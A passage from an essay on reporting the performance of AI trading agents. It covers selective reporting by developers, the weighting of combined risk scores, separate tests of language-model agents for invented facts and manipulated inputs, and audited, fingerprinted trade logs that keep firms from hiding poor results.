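A drawback of reporting many measures is that developers can emphasize whichever looks best. If an agent has no skill and each of 12 independent measures has a 5 percent chance of looking impressive by luck, the chance that at least one does is 46 percent. Real measures overlap, so the chance would be lower, but a developer could still lead with the Sharpe ratio one month and the win rate the next.

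A developer who reports only one measure can still choose which one, so removing measures wouldn't prevent selective reporting. Naming the main measure before the test and keeping every row in the table, including those with unknown values, works better. The equal-prominence rule for advisers could also apply to risk. Anyone who quotes an agent's return in a headline or abstract would have to give the maximum drawdown and the length of the record beside it. A template can't enforce this, but journals, contest organisers and brokers could.

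A single combined score would be easier to use, especially on a platform that ranks thousands of agents, but the ranking can depend on how the score is weighted. Suppose a platform gives A 2 points out of 10 for its safety against higher costs and 8 for its drawdown, and gives B 8 and 3. With equal weights, B wins by 5.5 to 5.0. If drawdown counts for 60 percent of the score, A wins by 5.6 to 5.0. An owner with low trading costs and little tolerance for losses would want different weights from an owner with high costs and more tolerance for losses.

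A weighted average can also hide a disqualifying weakness behind a strength. An owner who can't afford to lose more than 20 percent should reject an agent that has already had a larger drawdown, however well it scores on costs. Minimum standards for each risk are therefore a better filter than a weighted average. A platform can still rank the agents that pass by a single score if it shows the component scores alongside it.

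Even a broader set of measures can be hard to combine. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that return, the Sharpe ratio and drawdown miss dangers such as invented facts, outdated information and manipulated inputs. They propose ten risk measures and combine them into a risk profile. On their measure of how well an agent uses current information, a lower score is better, so averaging it with measures where higher is better would give a meaningless number. A report on a language-model agent should include tests for these dangers but report them separately, since an agent can have a small drawdown simply because nobody has yet tried to deceive it.

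Most of the one-page report reveals little about the strategies that firms may object to disclosing. Competitors who learn that B made 20 trades, paid 5 bp per side and took 75 percent of its losses on one trade still don't know what it bought or why. Prompts and detailed trade logs are more sensitive, particularly if the agent still holds the positions or repeats the same pattern.

A firm can publish the results of its trades without naming the assets, delay the full log until the positions have closed, or let an independent auditor check the log in private. Similarly, firms that follow the Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS) can already hire outside verifiers. Auditors would need the broker's records as well as the firm's own, since an error in the agent's software could affect both the trades and the log.

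A firm could also publish a digital fingerprint of its log each day, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the log later. This would prove that the firm had not edited the record, but not that it had shown every record it kept. A firm with 20 agents could publish fingerprints for all of them under different names and later reveal only the best one. To prevent this, the firm would have to register all its agents with the auditor before they start trading and report every agent's results, including those of agents it shut down.
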